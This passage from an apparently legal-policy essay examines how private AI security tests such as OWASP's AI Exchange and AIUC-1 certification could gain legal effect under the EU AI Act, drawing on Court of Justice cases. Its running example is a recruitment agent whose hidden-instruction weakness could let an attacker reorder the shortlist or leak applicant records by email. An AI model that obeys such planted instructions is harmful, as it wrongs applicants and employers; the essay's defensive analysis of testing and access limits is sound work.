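Copying private text into official standards is the most promising route, and OWASP is already using it. The OWASP AI Exchange says it has contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282 and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090 through an official liaison. Its founder, Rob van der Veer, is a co-editor in CEN and CENELEC. Anyone may reuse the Exchange's text without permission or credit, so copyright does not prevent standards bodies from copying it.

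OWASP's contribution was longer than the May 2026 draft, whose contents list ends at page 55, so the working group must have cut or condensed much of the material. Some of it may also have reached the draft indirectly. The definition of data poisoning in the iTeh Standards sample is adapted from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, to which the Exchange also contributed.

If OWASP text is included in a harmonised standard, national bodies vote on it, the Commission reviews it, and OWASP cannot change the standard by editing its website. The Court of Justice explained the legal effect of citing a standard in *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016). A builder had sued a supplier of crushed stone after floors cracked in a Dublin youth centre, and the contract relied on a national version of a harmonised standard. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard, although a private organisation had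 written it, because the standard formed part of EU law. It stressed that the Commission had requested and supervised the standard and published its reference. If the Commission cites prEN 18282, the Court could therefore interpret any OWASP text it contains.

A pass mark for detectors is much less likely to gain legal effect this way. The May draft shows no sign of one, and if the enquiry result is positive, JTC 21 could leave new material for the next version. A negative result would give OWASP and others a better chance of getting one added, because the working group would have to revise the text anyway.

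#### Referring to a private test

The standard could instead make a private document a normative reference. According to Smith, a standard must list all such references in clause 2, and the May draft lists none there. The draft has an informative annex on related standards and a bibliography, but a mention in either would not oblige anyone to run a test.

The ISO/IEC drafting rules, which CEN and CENELEC largely follow, allow normative references to documents from other publishers, including private ones, if the committee considers the document widely accepted and authoritative and the publisher makes it available on fair terms. A committee would be unlikely to consider a certification scheme launched in 2025 widely accepted and authoritative.

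A reference to a private standard also has to account for updates. If it names a dated edition, only that edition applies, and its tests soon become too easy because the attacks are out of date. If it names no edition, the private body can change what providers are legally expected to do without asking the Commission, which could hardly accept that for a standard it has reviewed line by line. JTC 21 would do better to copy the test method into the harmonised standard and let testers choose current attacks.

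#### Common specifications

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A second condition is that no standard has been cited for the requirement and none is expected within a reasonable time. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline, which meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet while prEN 18282 is forecast for publication in January 2027. The 2026 amendment also made common specifications less urgent by postponing the duties.

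This could change quickly if the enquiry or the Commission's review went badly. The Commission could then take suitable text for a common specification from any source that allowed it, and the AI Exchange would be an obvious choice. Providers would have less freedom than under a harmonised standard, because Article 41 requires those who depart from a common specification to justify that their own solution is at least as good.

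*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), a court case about cigarettes, suggests what could go wrong if the Commission merely referred to another body's test. EU law caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and prescribes ISO methods for measuring them. A machine smokes the cigarette with the ventilation holes in its filter uncovered. Smokers partly cover these holes with their lips and fingers, so they take in more than the machine records. A Dutch foundation that works to prevent young people from smoking challenged the methods. A detector test with fixed attacks similarly gives a reassuring figure because nobody in the test behaves like a real attacker.

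The Court upheld the law's reference to the ISO methods, even though the tobacco industry had helped write them. But the EU had never published the methods in the Official Journal, so the Court held that they bound companies with access to them through national standards bodies, but not the general public. The authorities therefore could not simply rely on the ISO methods against the foundation, and would need a method suited to how people actually smoke.

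In the recruitment agent's case, this reasoning would help a rejected applicant or a campaign group. If a common specification referred to a detector test that only paying customers could read, the provider could not easily treat the test as conclusive against them. The parallel is not exact, because the tobacco law made the ISO methods compulsory, while Article 41 leaves providers an alternative. The Commission could avoid the problem by publishing the whole test in the Official Journal.

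#### EU cybersecurity certificates

An AIUC-1 certificate does not qualify a system for the presumption in Article 42(2). The system needs a certificate or statement of conformity under a scheme that the Commission has adopted under the Cybersecurity Act and whose reference has been published in the Official Journal.

The Commission adopted its first scheme, for IT products, in January 2024, more than four years after the Cybersecurity Act took effect. A scheme must first use international, European or national standards. If none is suitable, it can use technical specifications, including private ones, that meet criteria in the EU's Standardisation Regulation. One criterion is that a non-profit membership organisation wrote them through an open process. OWASP might meet that criterion, but AIUC would not, because it is a company with investors. If no specifications meet the criteria, the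 scheme can set its own requirements.

Two reforms could change these rules. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that aims to have certification schemes ready within 12 months by default. Parliament and Council would first have to pass the law, and even on that timetable, a scheme for AI agents requested today would arrive around the time the duties begin. The Commission also plans to revise the Standardisation Regulation, which reserves harmonised standards for CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Opening that list to private bodies would matter far more to OWASP than any of the routes above, but it would be a large political step.

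#### The Cyber Resilience Act

Under Recital 77 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates this. This does not extend to the AI Act's accuracy or robustness requirements. The provider's risk assessment should also consider AI-specific weaknesses, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights.

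The provider of the recruitment agent could cite a private test as one piece of evidence in the file behind its declaration, for example to show that it had looked for hidden instructions. For a presumption under the Cyber Resilience Act, the provider would again need a standard that the Commission had cited under that Act. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first standard to support the Act appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets general security principles. More than 30 others are in preparation.

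Many recruitment agents may not be able to use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including the remote services those products need to work, but an agent that employers use only through a web browser is probably a service outside its scope. Where the Cyber Resilience Act does apply, its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for recruitment systems. A provider that wanted to use this route from the first day would therefore have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act before those duties begin.

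#### Benchmarks that the Commission encourages

Article 15(2) is the only one of these provisions that mentions benchmarks, but it is the weakest because it has the Commission encourage their development without giving a presumption of conformity to systems that meet them. It refers to accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", without naming cybersecurity. An attack success rate could count as such a metric, so the wording probably does not exclude a benchmark for prompt injection.

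Cooperating with the Commission could suit MLCommons or a university group, because the Commission can work with outside organisations without adopting their work as law. A benchmark could later become part of a standard. JTC 21 would find it easier to write acceptance criteria if hundreds of providers had already published comparable results.

### Influence without a presumption

A private test can shape what providers do before it gains any legal status. The Act measures compliance against the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the stated aim of prEN 18282 is to reduce risks "in line with the state of the art". Gornet and Maxwell note that documents from outside the official system can influence harmonised standards by becoming established on the market and shaping that state of the art. If most recruitment software companies tested for the risks on OWASP's list, an authority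 could reasonably ask the others why they had not.

Buyers will probably be the first to push providers towards certification. Fin, which sells customer service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that certified companies receive a badge for their websites and sales material. An employer comparing two recruitment agents may choose the one with the badge, and after losing a few contracts the other provider would apply for certification too. Zeltser considers demand from buyers the clearest reason to seek the certificate.

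BSI offers AIUC-1 certification, which combines adversarial tests with a structured audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). AIUC-1 has no official standing under the AI Act, but a buyer could easily assume that it has such standing in Europe because BSI is also Britain's national standards body and a member of CEN.

Insurers can make a recommended standard a condition of cover. AIUC sells insurance for agents that hold its certificate. If other insurers did the same and an employer's policy covered only certified agents, the recruitment agent's provider would have to pass the private test to keep the employer as a customer, whatever the harmonised standard required.

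Courts can use private tests as evidence. In *James Elliott*, the Court held that the presumption under EU product law did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was fit for purpose under the law on sales. If the recruitment agent leaked 40,000 applicants' records and the employer sued the provider for breach of contract, the provider could show that it had followed a cited standard and still lose. The employer's expert might testify that a free, widely used OWASP test would have revealed the weakness in an afternoon.

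Passing a private test proves little, because the provider may have chosen an easy scope, but ignoring a well-known test looks careless. A cautious provider will therefore run the popular tests even if it doubts their quality, which makes them more popular.

Endorsements can add to this impression. TechIntelPro's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI Security Risks Released by Experts* reports that the list's reviewers included the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission. Taking part in a review does not bind the Commission, and a provider could not rely on its participation before an authority.

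National law could also give a private certificate legal force. In *Fra.bo* (C-171/11, 2012), German rules presumed that plumbing fittings were compliant if a private association, the DVGW, had certified them. An Italian manufacturer that lost its certificate could hardly sell its fittings in Germany. The Court held that the EU's rules on free movement of goods applied to the association. Gornet and Maxwell cite the case to show that harmonised standards can be mandatory in practice, but it is even more relevant to private schemes because the DVGW was applying its own standard. If a member state's authorities treated one company's detector certificate as the only practical proof of security, providers from other countries might have a similar complaint.

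### The case for private standards

Private bodies can work faster than official standards bodies. OWASP released its agentic list five months before prEN 18282 went to enquiry. The Commission's Joint Research Centre acknowledges that creating a standard from scratch can take a long time because many stakeholders have to agree. A private tester can add a new attack to its tests within weeks, which matters because attackers adapt to each defence.

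Speed matters less for the rest of a standard. The rule that an agent should not have more access than it needs will still be sound in 2030. A harmonised standard could set lasting rules like this one and the conditions for a fair test, and private bodies could supply the attacks used in it.

Private bodies also attract people who build and attack these systems. The AI Exchange has more than 170 authors, including researchers, practitioners and vendors. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that involving such people makes standards "practical and fair, and not made in an ivory tower". He was proposing a press campaign, so the phrase is partly advertising, but the Commission defends the presence of industry engineers in JTC 21 on the same grounds.

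### The case against, and some replies

The most serious objection is that companies may set their own test. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also helps customers fix gaps before their tests. The customer chooses the auditor. Because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", the customer also decides which product and tools the certificate covers. The recruitment agent's provider could therefore certify a version without the email tool. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

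AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would cost them money, because their insurance covers losses on certified agents. *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says that the certificate and the insurance are separate products. The founders' argument is somewhat convincing for a stolen database, which could lead to a large claim. It is much weaker for a manipulated hiring shortlist. An applicant who loses an interview as a result is the kind of person the AI Act exists largely to protect, but she will probably never find out, so nobody makes a claim and the insurer loses nothing.

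Companies that sell agents also helped to write AIUC-1. Mindgard lists Microsoft, UiPath and ElevenLabs among those that gave technical advice. The official standards bodies face criticism that is at least as serious. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) argues that large companies dominate official standard-setting and that civil society often has only observer status. But the official process includes a public enquiry and a review by the Commission. AIUC-1 has no equivalent of either, which is a good reason not to give it legal effect in its present form.

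Official standards bodies charge more than private ones, which weakens the objection that private standards are paywalled. Even the official bodies' drafts cost money, and DIN sells the final draft of the international standard *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) from €233.60. OWASP's AI Exchange is free, although so is the European standard EN 304 223.

The Court of Justice has begun to address paywalls on standards that form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on preparing coated objects, such as jewellery, for nickel testing. The Commission refused because of copyright. The Court annulled the refusal, reasoning that people need to be able to read such standards. The nickel standard was a particularly clear case, because EU chemicals law made its use compulsory.

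The ruling would probably cover a private detector test that JTC 21 copied into a cited standard. The test's owner would then have to accept that people could get it free from the Commission. A company that earns money from its test might refuse permission, but OWASP would lose no income. The Court did not decide what happens to a private document that a harmonised standard only refers to, which is another argument for copying the text.

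The last objection is that detection could replace limits on access. A detection rate is a single number that buyers can compare and providers can advertise, while a list of permissions takes effort to read. A provider might therefore spend its budget on raising the detector's score from 97% to 99% and leave the email tool able to write to anyone. ISO27001security makes a related point about ISO/IEC 27090, whose focus on detection seems to imply that security measures cannot deal with an unnoticed attack. Active responses may depend on detection, but passive controls, such as fixed email templates, work without it.

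The private documents do cover such limits. The agentic Top 10 promotes "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that every agent should have no more access than its approved task requires, and its scheme includes controls on which tools an agent may call and how often. Both are clearer on this point than the visible parts of prEN 18282.

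The greater danger is that only part of a private standard gains legal effect. If JTC 21 borrowed a detector test without the accompanying limits on tools, the presumption of conformity would rest on the weaker half of the defence. A sensible detection standard would require testers to report what the agent could still do if the detector missed an attack. For the recruitment agent, they might report that a hidden instruction could make it move one applicant up the shortlist but not send anyone's records outside the company.
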